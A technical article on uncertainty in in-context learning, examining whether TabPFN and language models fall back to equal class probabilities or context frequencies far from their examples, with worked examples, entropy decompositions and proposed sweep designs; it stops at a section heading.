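# Do in-context learners fall back to maximum-entropy predictions far from their data, and how can this be detected?

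## In-context prediction and the two kinds of uncertainty

In in-context learning, a trained model receives labelled examples as part of its input and uses them to predict the label of a new case, with no change to its weights. Large language models do this when a prompt contains a few worked examples. Other models do it for tables of data, where they now compete with the best conventional methods. It is less clear what such a model outputs when the new case lies far from every example. For classification, it may output the maximum-entropy prediction, which gives every class equal probability. TabPFN, the best-known tabular model, comes close to this far from its examples. But the probabilities may be equal either because the outcome is random or because the examples carry no information about it, and more data helps only in the second case.

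Take a made-up maintenance log for six pumps, with a seventh whose fate is unknown.

| Pump | Temperature (°C) | Vibration (mm/s) | Failed within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 1.2 | no |
| B | 44 | 1.9 | no |
| C | 47 | 1.5 | no |
| D | 49 | 2.2 | no |
| E | 61 | 3.8 | yes |
| F | 63 | 4.4 | yes |
| G | 62 | 4.1 | ? |

The six labelled rows are the context, and pump G is the query. A conventional method would fit a new model to the six rows and then apply it to G. An in-context learner takes all seven rows as one input and returns probabilities for G, such as 0.9 for failure, in one pass through the network. The same network can handle a table about wine or credit risk without changing its weights. Its weights were learned earlier, from a large collection of other datasets called the pretraining tasks.

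G is an easy case because its readings lie between those of two pumps that failed. A pump running at 140 °C with almost no vibration would be harder, because nothing in the log resembles it. A model might fall back to 0.5 for each class, or to the context frequencies, which are the shares of the classes among the labelled rows (here 0.67 for "no" and 0.33 for "yes"). These two defaults are easy to confuse because they coincide when the context has equal numbers of each class.

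### Training a prior-data fitted network

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced the design behind TabPFN, the prior-data fitted network or PFN. It needs only a prior from which a computer can draw samples, meaning a probability distribution over rules that link inputs to labels. Training then repeats one cycle a great many times:

1. Draw a rule from the prior, for instance "pumps tend to fail above a certain temperature", with a particular threshold and a particular amount of noise.
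2. Generate a dataset of inputs and labels from that rule.
3. Hide the labels of some rows. These rows become queries, and the others form the context.
4. Run the network on the context and the queries, and compute the log loss, −log q, where q is the probability that the network gave to the true hidden label. Adjust the weights to lower it.

The split between context and queries varies randomly across datasets, so the network trains on both short and long contexts. After training, the weights stay fixed, and a user's real table replaces the synthetic context.

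Bayes' theorem appears nowhere in this cycle, yet the result approximates Bayesian prediction. To see why, fix one context and one query, and imagine that this pair turns up again and again in the stream of synthetic data. Different rules can produce the same six rows, so the hidden label will not always be the same. Say it is "yes" in a fraction r of the cases. A network that outputs q for "yes" then has an average loss of −r log q − (1 − r) log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = r. And r is exactly the probability of "yes" among all the rules that could have produced this context, each counted in proportion to how often it does so. Statisticians call the resulting distribution the posterior predictive distribution:

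p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Here D is the context, x the query, y its label and θ a rule. The posterior p(θ | D) is the plausibility of each rule given the context, and the integral averages the rules' predictions, weighted by the posterior. Suppose only two rules remain plausible for the pump log: one that ties failure to heat, with posterior probability 0.6, and one that ties it to vibration, with 0.4. For a hot pump that barely vibrates, the first rule gives a 0.95 chance of failure and the second 0.05. The posterior predictive probability of failure is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59.

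Müller and colleagues prove the general statement by showing that the expected loss equals the cross-entropy between the posterior predictive distribution and the network's output, averaged over contexts and queries from the prior. Up to a constant, this is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when they agree. Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026) state in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* that exact agreement requires a sufficiently expressive network, enough synthetic datasets, and an optimiser that finds the global minimum. No real network meets all of these conditions. The loss is also an average, so a combination of context and query that the prior rarely generates contributes almost nothing to it. A network can be badly wrong on such combinations and still have a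 near-minimal loss.

The approximation can be very good where the prior does supply many training examples. Müller and colleagues trained PFNs on functions drawn from a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model whose exact posterior predictive distribution has a formula. With two data points in the context, the network's means and confidence bands were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. Once trained, a PFN also needs little computation to make predictions, whereas conventional Bayesian computation starts again for every new dataset. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes this as moving the computation into a single pretraining phase and spreading it over all later uses.

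### TabPFN and its versions

TabPFN applies this recipe to tables. Its developer, Prior Labs, has released new versions quickly, and a finding about one version may not hold for the next. The sizes below come from Prior Labs' technical report on the current version, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), and the dates from 2025 onwards come from the company's documentation page, *Models*.

| Version | Published | Rows | Features | Parameters (classifier) |
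|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-v1 | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN-v2 | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million |
| TabPFN-2.6 | April 2026 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

The largest row and feature counts do not always combine. For TabPFN-3, the company validated a million rows only with up to 200 features.

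The prior behind these models is a program that generates synthetic tables. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a program that first picks the number of rows and features. It then draws a causal graph, in which each variable depends on its parents plus some noise, and fills in the values starting from the roots. Finally, it picks some variables as features and another as the label. Prior Labs trained TabPFN-3 on more than 8 trillion tokens of this synthetic data and no real tables.

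TabPFN-3 computes class probabilities by comparing the query with every row of the context and taking a weighted average of the rows' labels, so a class gains probability only from rows with that label. TabPFN-3.5 keeps this kind of readout for classification and, for numerical labels, predicts a distribution over fixed bins. By default, it averages eight such predictions, each from a differently permuted copy of the table.

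TabPFN has strong rivals. In September 2026, Prior Labs reported that TabPFN-3.5 ranked first on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets. Two months later, *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) described an Amazon model, also pretrained on synthetic data, that leads the benchmark's single models.

### Language models with examples in the prompt

A language model can do the same task with the pump log written as text. The prompt lists the six rows with their outcomes, then G's temperature and vibration, and the model's probabilities for the next word serve as its prediction. As with TabPFN, the weights stay fixed and the output is a distribution over labels.

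The resemblance is weaker in theory. Nobody trained the language model on datasets from a stated prior, so there is no known posterior predictive distribution for its output to approximate. Shuffling the rows in the context can also change a language model's prediction, because the model reads them as a sequence. A PFN's prediction stays the same because Müller and colleagues left out the part of the transformer that encodes position. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, address this by averaging the language model's predictions over several shuffles of the examples.

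Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models have the martingale property, which every Bayesian predictor has when the order of the data is irrelevant. Suppose a model generates further examples from its own predictions, adds them to the context, and then predicts the query. Under the martingale property, the average prediction over many repetitions equals the original one, because the generated examples contain no new information. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 satisfied the property on short runs of generated data but violated it in some settings, with predictions drifting as the runs grew longer. Those models are now old, but TabPFN, which is not a language model, also violated the property in earlier work cited by Fortini and colleagues.

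Coin flips offer a simpler check because the Bayesian answer is known exactly. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the predicted probability of heads after t flips with h heads should be (h + 1)/(t + 2). *BayesBench* (2026) gave language models 100 flips, one per turn, from coins with a 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 chance of heads. Predictions mostly moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5 and larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 1. An earlier study, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), judged the updating more favourably and attributed the errors to poor starting beliefs. In either case, a language model's prediction near 0.5 is ambiguous, since it may only reflect a failure to use the examples.

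### Two senses of "far"

"Far from the data" can mean far from the context, or unlike anything in the pretraining tasks. The Gaussian-process experiment separates the two because Müller and colleagues drew all their training inputs from between 0 and 1. Suppose the context inputs all lie between 0.1 and 0.2. A query at 0.9 is far from the context, but pretraining included many similar cases, and the loss pushed the network towards the Bayesian answer. Pretraining never included queries at 5, so the network's output there is a by-product of its architecture and of weights tuned for other inputs.

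Conversely, a query can be close to many labelled rows in the context while the task is unlike those the prior covers, for example because the label depends on whether a serial number is prime. The prediction may then be poor despite the nearby labelled rows.

Throughout, a "far query" means one far from the context. This distance is easy to measure, whereas measuring distance from the pretraining distribution requires knowledge of that distribution, which users of a language model do not have. Which queries are far in both senses also changes from version to version. Prior Labs added out-of-distribution tasks to the prior for TabPFN-3, with the stated aim of moving from interpolation to extrapolation, so some queries outside the range of the context now resemble the network's pretraining tasks.

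The network may not receive the full distance either. TabPFN-3.5 encodes each value partly by its rank among the context values in the same column. Once a pump is hotter than every pump in the log, further heating doesn't change its rank. The network also receives a standardised version of the raw temperature, which keeps increasing until the software clips it at 100.

### Measuring noise and ignorance

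Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. For class probabilities p₁, …, p_K it is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A certain prediction has entropy 0. With two classes, 0.9 against 0.1 gives 0.325 nats, and the maximum, at 0.5 each, is ln 2 = 0.693. With K classes the maximum is ln K, so ten equally likely classes give 2.303. The context frequencies of the pump log, 0.67 and 0.33, come to 0.637 nats, not far below the maximum, and a high entropy is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is actually uniform.

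The entropy of the posterior predictive distribution is the total uncertainty. Jayasekera and colleagues give the standard way to split it:

H[p(y | x, D)] = E[H[p(y | x, θ)]] + I(y; θ | x, D)

E averages over rules, weighted by their posterior probability. The first term is the average entropy the label would still have if we knew which rule was true. This is the aleatoric uncertainty, the part due to noise. The second term, the mutual information between the label and the rule, is the epistemic uncertainty, the part due to not knowing which rule is true.

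In the two-rule example above, each rule alone gives a nearly certain prediction (0.95 or 0.05), with an entropy of 0.199 nats. The combined prediction of 0.59 has an entropy of 0.677 nats, and the difference of 0.478 nats is epistemic. The combined prediction is close to 0.5 because the two rules give opposite predictions for hot, still pumps, each with near certainty. Read alone, 0.59 could be mistaken for evidence that these pumps fail more or less at random.

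Jayasekera and colleagues point out that the mutual information can be read in two ways. It measures disagreement, as in the pump example, because it equals the average divergence between each rule's prediction and the combined one. It also measures expected learning, which is how much the query's true label would reveal, on average, about which rule is correct. People who choose experiments care about the epistemic term in particular for this second reason, since an expensive measurement at a point where all the uncertainty is noise will teach them nothing about the rule.

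The aleatoric term estimates the noise by averaging over the rules still consistent with the context. This estimate converges to the true noise only if the posterior concentrates on the true rule as data accumulate. For a query far from the context data, the context has ruled out very little, so the estimate may come almost entirely from the prior.

Numerical labels allow a parallel split of the variance:

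Var[y | x, D] = E[Var[y | x, θ]] + Var[E[y | x, θ]]

The first term is again aleatoric, the average noise variance across the rules, and the second is epistemic, the variance of the rules' mean predictions. If two equally plausible rules predict 10 and 20, each with a noise variance of 4, the total variance is 4 + 25 = 29. The formula also works for yes/no labels coded as 1 and 0.

### Three coins, one prediction

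The simplest version of the problem is predicting a coin flip, which has no inputs and one unknown parameter, the probability of heads. This example uses three coins, each about to be flipped for the first time.

The first coin is known to be fair. The second has an unknown bias drawn from the Beta(1,1) distribution, which makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The third is either two-headed or two-tailed, with equal probability. For all three, the posterior predictive probability of heads is 0.5 and the total entropy is 0.693 nats.

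The fair coin has only one possible rule, with an entropy of 0.693 nats, so all of its uncertainty is aleatoric. For the third coin, each of the two possible rules completely determines the outcome, so the aleatoric term is 0 and all 0.693 nats are epistemic. For the Beta(1,1) coin, the aleatoric uncertainty is the average of −θ ln θ − (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ) over all θ from 0 to 1. Each of the two terms integrates to 1/4, giving 0.5 nats, and the remaining 0.193 nats are epistemic.

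| Coin | Prediction for heads | Aleatoric (nats) | Epistemic (nats) | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Prediction after one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bias from Beta(1,1) | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0.667 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

In the middle row, every bias is equally likely. This is about as little as one can know about a coin, yet 72 per cent of the entropy counts as noise. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) discusses whether this split is right. One could argue from the principle of maximum entropy that the uniform belief should have the highest epistemic uncertainty. The counterargument is that the uniform belief maximises uncertainty about the parameter, whereas what matters for a prediction is uncertainty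 about the outcome. Mutual information follows the second view, and is higher for the third coin because a single flip settles everything about that coin but little about the second. This convention is defensible, but it means that a modest epistemic figure does not imply much knowledge of the rule. Variance ranks the coins in the same order but attributes a third of the Beta(1,1) coin's uncertainty to ignorance, instead of 28 per cent.

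None of this is visible in the prediction itself. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates this with the first two coins, explaining that forming the predictive distribution averages out the epistemic uncertainty. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) uses the first and third. Predictions other than 0.5 can hide the same difference. In *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021), one agent believes that each flip of a coin independently has a 2/3 chance of landing heads. Another believes there is a 2/3 chance that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it never does. Both give heads a probability of 2/3 on any single flip, but they differ over longer runs. The first puts the chance of ten tails in a row at 1 in 59,049, and the second puts it at 1 in 3.

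If TabPFN outputs 0.5 for a query far from its data, that output could correspond to any of the three coins. Fortini and colleagues complain that PFNs are routinely advertised in the literature as giving uncertainty estimates directly in their output, which is true only of total uncertainty. No formula applied to that number alone can separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because the number is the same for all three coins. Falck and colleagues describe this as a problem of identifiability, since the belief about a coin's bias is determined by predictions for whole sequences of flips but not by predictions for one step ahead. The last column of the table shows that the coins can be told apart after a single head. The predicted probability of heads on the next flip stays at 0.5 for the fair coin, but rises to 2/3 for the coin of unknown bias and to 1 for the third.

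## Measuring class probabilities as queries move away from the context

Sweeps can show whether a model that predicts 0.5 for one far query would also predict 0.5 at twice the distance, or with a different mix of classes in the context. Each sweep fixes the context, moves a query outward in steps, and records the probability of every class at each step. With two features, a grid of queries covers all directions and gives a map of the probabilities. Entropy alone is not enough, because probabilities of 0.8/0.2 and 0.2/0.8 have the same entropy but favour different classes.

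### Choosing distances and directions

Raw units are a poor measure of distance because features vary on different scales. In the log of six pumps, the standard deviation is about 8 °C for temperature and 1.2 mm/s for vibration, so a difference of 1 mm/s is a much larger step than a difference of 1 °C. The same problem arises in *TabPFN Extensions for Interpretable Geotechnical Modelling* (2026), which maps TabPFN's predictions of soil type from two features, a penetration-test count (in hammer blows) and the speed of shear waves in the ground (in metres per second). It measures how isolated a test sample is by counting the context rows within a radius of 50. That radius combines the two units, so a change of units would change which rows count as neighbours.

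Measuring each feature in units of its own spread avoids this. A query at distance r in direction u has, for feature j, the value

xⱼ = mⱼ + r sⱼ uⱼ

where mⱼ and sⱼ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the context, and u has length 1. A pump at 140 °C with average vibration is then at r ≈ 11. Distances that double (0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64) cover a wide range with few queries.

The sweep should start inside the context, to distinguish a model that reverts to 0.5 from one that predicts 0.5 everywhere. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a study of ordinary classifiers, tested extrapolation with 130 queries, at 26 logarithmically spaced radii in each of five directions. Because the radii ran only from 700 to 1,000, the test measures behaviour very far out but cannot show where the predictions begin to change.

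The distance from the mean, r, can also be a poor measure of how far a query is from the context. If the context forms a ring, its mean lies in the empty middle, so a query with a small r can be far from every context row. If hot pumps usually vibrate, a hot pump that doesn't vibrate is more unusual than one that does, even at the same r. It helps to also record the distance to the nearest context row, in the same standardised units.

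The direction of the sweep matters even more, because a sweep along the decision boundary can look just like a fallback to equal probabilities. If failure depends only on temperature, with a boundary at 55 °C, and the sweep increases vibration while holding temperature at 55 °C, a model that had learned the rule perfectly would give 0.5 at every distance. On the soil map, TabPFN's confidence is low in a corner with few samples, but that corner also lies near the decision boundary, so the missing data may not be the cause. A sweep therefore needs several directions, including at least one for each class that leads deep into that class's region.

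With many features, a sweep can also move either one feature or all of them. If only one column out of a hundred goes far out of range, the model may rely on the other 99, whose values are still familiar. The two sweeps therefore test different things, and both take little compute.

### Settings that alter the recorded probabilities

TabPFN's software transforms the inputs before the network receives them, and adjusts the outputs afterwards. Both steps can create or hide a fallback.

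The first precaution is to compute the input scaling from the context alone. An older page of the TabPFN documentation lists this as the default, with an option to include the queries. If the queries were included, a single query at 64 standard deviations would stretch the scale and squeeze the context rows together, so the context would no longer stay fixed across the sweep.

TabPFN-3.5 rank-encodes and clips its inputs, so the network may not receive the full distance between a query and the context. Earlier versions have similar steps. In TabPFN-3, some ensemble members use robust scaling and soft clipping, and others use quantile transformations, which work by rank. An older version, described on Prior Labs' *TabPFNClassifier* page, appended the original columns to the quantile-transformed ones in some members by default, so those members still received the distance. A flat stretch in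 the curve can therefore mean that the prediction has settled or that preprocessing has turned different queries into the same input. Comparing the transformed queries shows whether they are still different.

Other in-context learners also have thresholds. The tabular model TabICL has a default outlier threshold of four standard deviations, according to the documentation of LAMDA-TALENT, a toolbox for tabular learning. A kink in the curve near r = 4 could come from this threshold.

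Averaging over the ensemble can also produce a probability of 0.5 when no member's prediction is close to that. This happens, for example, if half the members give 0.95 for a class and half give 0.05. Saving each member's predictions separately and repeating the sweep with different ensemble sizes addresses this problem. The default ensemble size has changed from four in the older documentation to eight now.

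The averaging method also affects the ensemble's prediction. The R interface to TabPFN in tidymodels, a collection of statistical packages, averages probabilities by default, whereas TabICL averages logits, the unnormalised scores that the softmax function converts to probabilities. If two ensemble members give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.40, averaging the probabilities gives 0.70, while averaging the logits gives 0.89 because a very confident member has more influence on the logit average.

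Softmax temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the output by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. According to Prior Labs, the default is 1.0 for TabPFN-3.5 but 0.9 for TabPFN-3 and earlier. Temperatures other than 1 leave equal probabilities unchanged but distort predictions that match unequal class frequencies in the context. At T = 0.9, a prediction of 0.80/0.20 becomes 0.82/0.18, and its entropy falls from 0.500 to 0.466 nats. Explicitly setting T to 1 removes this distortion and makes versions comparable.

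The `balance_probabilities` option can distort the measurement more. It reweights the output so that each class counts equally, which helps with some performance metrics. If the context has an 80/20 split and the software divides each probability by the class's share, a prediction of 0.8/0.2 far from the context becomes 0.5/0.5, which looks like a maximum-entropy prediction, and a true 0.5/0.5 becomes 0.2/0.8. The option should be off during a sweep.

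One context may be unusual by chance, so the sweep needs repeating on fresh contexts from the same source. Jayasekera and colleagues averaged their curves of uncertainty against context size over 10 datasets, and Fortini and colleagues averaged theirs over 50. Averaging the probabilities can hide confident predictions, as it can with ensemble members. If the far prediction is 0.9 in half the contexts and 0.1 in the others, the mean is 0.5 even though every prediction is confident. Measuring each prediction's distance from each possible default, and then averaging those distances, avoids this problem.

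### Equal probabilities, context frequencies or a continued trend

As a query moves away from the context, the predicted class probabilities may approach equal values or the class frequencies in the context. They may also continue a trend from the data, as when logistic regression predicts a higher probability of failure the hotter a pump gets.

With a balanced context, predictions far from the data can't show whether a model falls back to equal probabilities or to the context's class frequencies, because the two are the same. An 80/20 context can distinguish them. Predictions should approach 0.5/0.5, with an entropy of 0.693 nats, if the model falls back to equal probabilities, and 0.8/0.2, with an entropy of 0.500 nats, if it falls back to the class frequencies.

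Class frequencies in the context are a plausible fallback for in-context learners, because ordinary neural networks often revert to the equivalent in their training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight image and text datasets and tested them on inputs increasingly unlike the training data. The predictions tended towards the constant that minimises training loss when the input is ignored. For a classifier trained with log loss, that constant is the share of each class among the training labels. One exception was images of digits altered to fool the network, where predictions were further from the constant than on ordinary images, even though the altered images were less like the training data. These networks learned by changing their weights, so the result suggests but does not establish that in-context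 learners behave similarly.

Kang and colleagues measured closeness to the constant with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the same measure suits a sweep. For a prediction p and a candidate c, it is

D(p‖c) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / cₖ)

When c gives all K classes equal probability, the divergence is ln K − H(p), which is how far the entropy is below its maximum. The table shows both measures for possible predictions far from an 80/20 context, with the majority class first.

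| Far prediction | Entropy (nats) | Divergence from equal probabilities | Divergence from context frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.223 |
| 0.65 / 0.35 | 0.647 | 0.046 | 0.061 |
| 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0 |
| 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.098 | 0.595 | 0.153 |
| 0.02 / 0.98 | 0.098 | 0.595 | 1.484 |

A modest divergence from the context frequencies does not show that the model has reverted to them, because a confident prediction for the majority class, as in the fourth row, is closer to those frequencies than 0.5/0.5 is. A sweep towards the minority class distinguishes reversion from a continued trend, since a continued trend there gives a very large divergence, as in the last row. The model's behaviour counts as a fallback only if the divergence shrinks towards zero with distance in every direction.

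Predictions can also be a compromise, as in the second row. Some departure from the raw frequencies is expected in a small context. A Bayesian predictor that ignores the features and uses the coin-flip formula (h + 1)/(t + 2) would predict 25/32, or 0.78, instead of 0.80 after seeing 24 of 30 rows in one class. Its divergence from the frequencies would be about 0.001, far too small to cause confusion.

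The continued trend has no fixed value, so it needs a reference model. One option is to fit a logistic regression to the same context and compute the divergence between its prediction and the in-context learner's at each distance. Far from the context, the logistic prediction gets so close to 0 or 1 that the divergence can be large even if the in-context learner also strongly favours the same class. Plotting the two probabilities together helps avoid misreading a large divergence.

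A further check is to repeat the sweep after making the minority class the majority, with the cluster positions unchanged. The far prediction will move from 0.8/0.2 to 0.2/0.8 if it follows the context frequencies, and stay at 0.5/0.5 if the default is equal probabilities.

### Two labelled points on a line

The simplest published curves are in *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (McCarter, 2025), which gave the first version of TabPFN a context of two single-feature rows, one red at −1 and one green at +1. TabPFN's predictions were more uncertain on the outer sides of both points than at the points themselves, whereas logistic regression would assign steadily higher probability to red toward the left and to green toward the right. TabPFN's curve also had a small wiggle between the points and was not symmetric. Averaging over an ensemble removed most of the wiggles and the asymmetry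 but kept the general shape, which McCarter found to resemble a weighting of the two examples by distance.

The outer bends are evidence against a continued trend, at least in the plotted range. They can't show which default the curve was approaching, because the context is balanced, with one red and one green example.

McCarter also repeated the red example while keeping a single green one, which is close to the imbalanced test. Red became more probable on the left, but green became more probable on the right, an effect he called bizarre and could not explain. A simple move towards the context frequencies should have made red more probable on both sides, and a fallback to equal probabilities does not explain the result either. Exact copies are an odd kind of imbalance, though, because they add no new positions and real tables seldom contain the same row many times. An imbalanced context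 for a sweep should have distinct rows in both classes.

Factors other than distance also changed the curve. Duplicating the feature into 4, 16 or 64 identical columns pushed the probabilities away from 0.5, but copying both examples equally often had no visible effect. When the labels alternated periodically along the line, the predictions drifted towards 0.5 as the number of cycles in the context grew. TabPFN had not learned the pattern, and its predictions were uncertain even among the context examples, so a sweep needs nearby queries for comparison.

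When McCarter repeated the tests on version 2, the curves were worse, with many small bumps. He used that version's default setting, which adds a fingerprint to each row, a number computed from the row's contents that lets the model distinguish duplicates. A single query on a bumpy curve can land on a local peak or dip, so measuring the probabilities at each distance requires several closely spaced queries.

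His two-dimensional maps had one example per class and coloured each position by its most probable class. With 32 ensemble members, the first version roughly assigned each position to the class of the nearest example. These maps cannot show a fallback to maximum entropy, because with three classes, a top probability of 0.34 gets the same colour as one of 0.99.

### Two moons and three spirals

Fortini and colleagues report that, on two synthetic tests, TabPFN "reverts to a maximum-entropy predictive distribution" far from the data. They used version 2.5 with 64 ensemble members and a softmax temperature of 1.0.

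The first test uses two moons, a standard dataset of two interlocking half-circles, one per class. The second uses three spiral arms, one per class, that wind out from a common centre. Gaussian noise displaces the points in both datasets.

| Test | Context rows | Noise (standard deviation) | Horizontal range of queries | Vertical range of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons, low noise | 30 or 100 | 0.1 | −1.5 to 2.6 | −1.5 to 2.6 |
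| Two moons, high noise | 30 or 100 | 0.4 | −3.0 to 3.6 | −2.5 to 3.1 |
| Three spirals | 200 | 0.1 | −4 to 4 | −4 to 4 |

Each map uses a 100 × 100 grid of 10,000 queries. The design follows Jayasekera and colleagues, who ran both tests on language models, with a coarser grid and only 30 examples for the moons test. Their spirals were also noisier, with a noise setting of 1.2 before they shrank the inputs by a factor of 4.

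Fortini and colleagues mapped total entropy for TabPFN and found high values where the classes overlap, as expected, and also far from the data. Their method for splitting the uncertainty attributed little of it in the far region to ignorance. For the spirals, which have three classes, the maximum entropy is 1.099 nats.

These maps are good evidence that TabPFN 2.5's predictions become uncertain away from its examples. They are weaker evidence that it defaults to equal probabilities, because of limitations in the design that Fortini and colleagues do not raise.

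Most importantly, the classes are balanced. The moons generator splits its points equally between the classes by default, and the spirals are approximately balanced. The context frequencies are therefore about 1/2 for each moons class and 1/3 for each spirals class, and a model that reverted to these frequencies far from the data would produce the same maps. "Maximum-entropy" accurately describes the output, but the experiment can't show whether the model would still give equal probabilities if one class were four times as common.

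The grids also end close to the data. Without noise, the moons extend from −1 to 2 horizontally, so the low-noise grid ends 0.5 units past them on one side and 0.6 on the other, both less than one standard deviation. Vertically, it extends about three standard deviations beyond the upper moon. The spirals have a maximum radius of 4, which is also where their grid ends, so only its corners lie clearly outside the data, a little over one standard deviation from the outermost arm. No grid reaches five standard deviations from the mean along either axis, so a prediction that looks settled at the edge might still change at 10 or 50.

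The same group ran a longer sweep, but with one feature. The inputs had a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 3, the labels followed a logistic rule, and the queries went from −15 to 15, or from 5.5 standard deviations below the mean to 4.5 above. This sweep is better for detecting whether a model continues the trend. The true probability of class 1 is 0.01 at the left end and 0.96 at the right, so a model that extrapolated the rule would have an entropy of 0.07 nats at the left end and 0.16 at the right, whereas either default would give nearly 0.693. But the sweep cannot distinguish the two defaults, because the rule puts about 47 per cent of the labels in class 1. Fortini and colleagues' statement about maximum entropy concerns the moons and the spirals, not this sweep.

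Two features are also very few for a tabular model. *GOTabPFN* (2026), which adapts tabular models to high-dimensional data, reports results with many more. On Colon, a two-class dataset of gene measurements, the model's mean entropy was 0.106 nats on normal test inputs. It rose to 0.424 when Gaussian noise replaced the inputs, to 0.446 when shuffling within each column broke up the natural combinations of values, and to 0.360 for blank inputs with constant features. All three values are well below 0.693, the maximum for two classes. These inputs are unusual but not necessarily far from the data, since a shuffled column contains only values that occurred there. The means could also come from a mixture of predictions, some near 0.5 and others still confident. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that unusual inputs always produce equal probabilities.

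The default may also differ in later versions of TabPFN. Versions up to 2.6 computed class probabilities with a conventional output layer. TabPFN-3 instead uses a weighted average of the context labels. If it weighted every row equally for a query far from the context, the average would equal the class frequencies in the context.

A small change to the moons test would distinguish between the candidates. The modified test would use 24 points from one moon and 6 from the other, omit `balance_probabilities`, set the temperature to 1, and extend the queries to 64 standard deviations in several directions. A second run would swap the majority class. A far prediction that stays at 0.5/0.5 in both runs would support equal probabilities, and one that flips from about 0.8/0.2 to 0.2/0.8 would support context frequencies.

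## Measuring numerical predictions outside the range of the context

The maximum-entropy prediction is less obvious for a number than for a class. With two classes, it gives each a probability of one half. A distribution over an unbounded line can always be made wider, which raises its entropy, so a maximum exists only under some constraint. The uniform distribution has the highest entropy if the number must lie between two bounds, and the normal distribution does if the mean and variance are fixed.

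### Three possible defaults

TabPFN brings its own constraint, because it divides the possible targets into bins and returns a probability for each bin. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) writes the output in that paper's notation as

P(y ∈ Bₖ | x, D) = pₖ

where Bₖ is the k-th bin. Equal probability for every bin would be the literal counterpart of equal probability for every class. Its shape depends on the widths of the bins, however. Equally wide bins give a flat distribution. In the original PFN design, Müller and colleagues instead chose bins that were equally likely under the prior, which makes them narrow where targets are common. Equal bin probabilities then reproduce the prior's overall distribution of targets.

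A second possible default is the distribution of the context's own targets, which corresponds to the context frequencies in classification. The two defaults are easy to confuse because the bins shift and scale with the context's targets. TabPFN-v2 standardises the targets internally (Hoo, Müller and colleagues, 2025, *From Tables to Time*), so if the targets in one context vary twice as much as in another, the same bin probabilities describe a distribution twice as wide. A context whose targets form two separate clusters would help to tell the defaults apart, because the distribution of its targets has a gap in the middle, unlike a flat distribution.

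The remaining possibility is that the prediction continues the trend, with an interval that widens with distance from the context. Suppose the context has 11 rows with inputs 0, 1, …, 10 and targets 0, 2, …, 20, and the noise has a known standard deviation of 1. The query is at 30, where the rule y = 2x gives 60. The table is for equally wide bins from −50 to 70.

| Prediction at x = 30 | Mean | 95% interval | Width | Contains 60? | Interval score |
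|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat over the bins | 10 | −47 to 67 | 114 | yes | 114 |
| Spread of the context's targets | 10 | 0.5 to 19.5 | 19 | no | 1,639 |
| Continued trend | 60 | 54.9 to 65.1 | 10.2 | yes | 10.2 |

The last interval comes from the usual formula for a fitted line, which gives the prediction a standard deviation of

σ √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here σ is the noise, n is the number of rows and x̄ is the mean input. The result is 1.04 in the middle of the context and 2.60 at the query, because a small error in the slope changes the prediction more when the input is further from x̄.

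### Mean, width and coverage

A sweep for a numerical target should record the mean, the width of a central interval, and the coverage, which is the share of true labels that fall inside the interval. A 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the predicted distribution. This coverage is measured on noisy labels, so it differs from the coverage of a band for the underlying rule.

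None of the three measures is enough alone. The flat prediction in the table contains the truth, although its mean is off by 50. Coverage also needs to be reported by distance, because an average can hide a failure on the farthest queries. If coverage is 100 per cent on the nearest nine-tenths of the queries and 50 per cent on the rest, the average is still 95 per cent.

The interval score in the last column is the width of the interval plus, when a 95% interval misses the truth, 40 times the distance from the interval to the truth. Lower is better. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) use this score to compare TabPFN 2.5 with Gaussian processes in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*. A model can score well even when its mean predictions are poor. On one of their engineering problems, with 40 training rows and little noise, TabPFN had the better score,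 0.66 against 1.57 for the Gaussian process, although its typical error was larger, at 0.42 standard deviations of the target against 0.17. The Gaussian process scored worse because its intervals were far too narrow, and nearly all of its score came from misses.

### Four functions beyond their range

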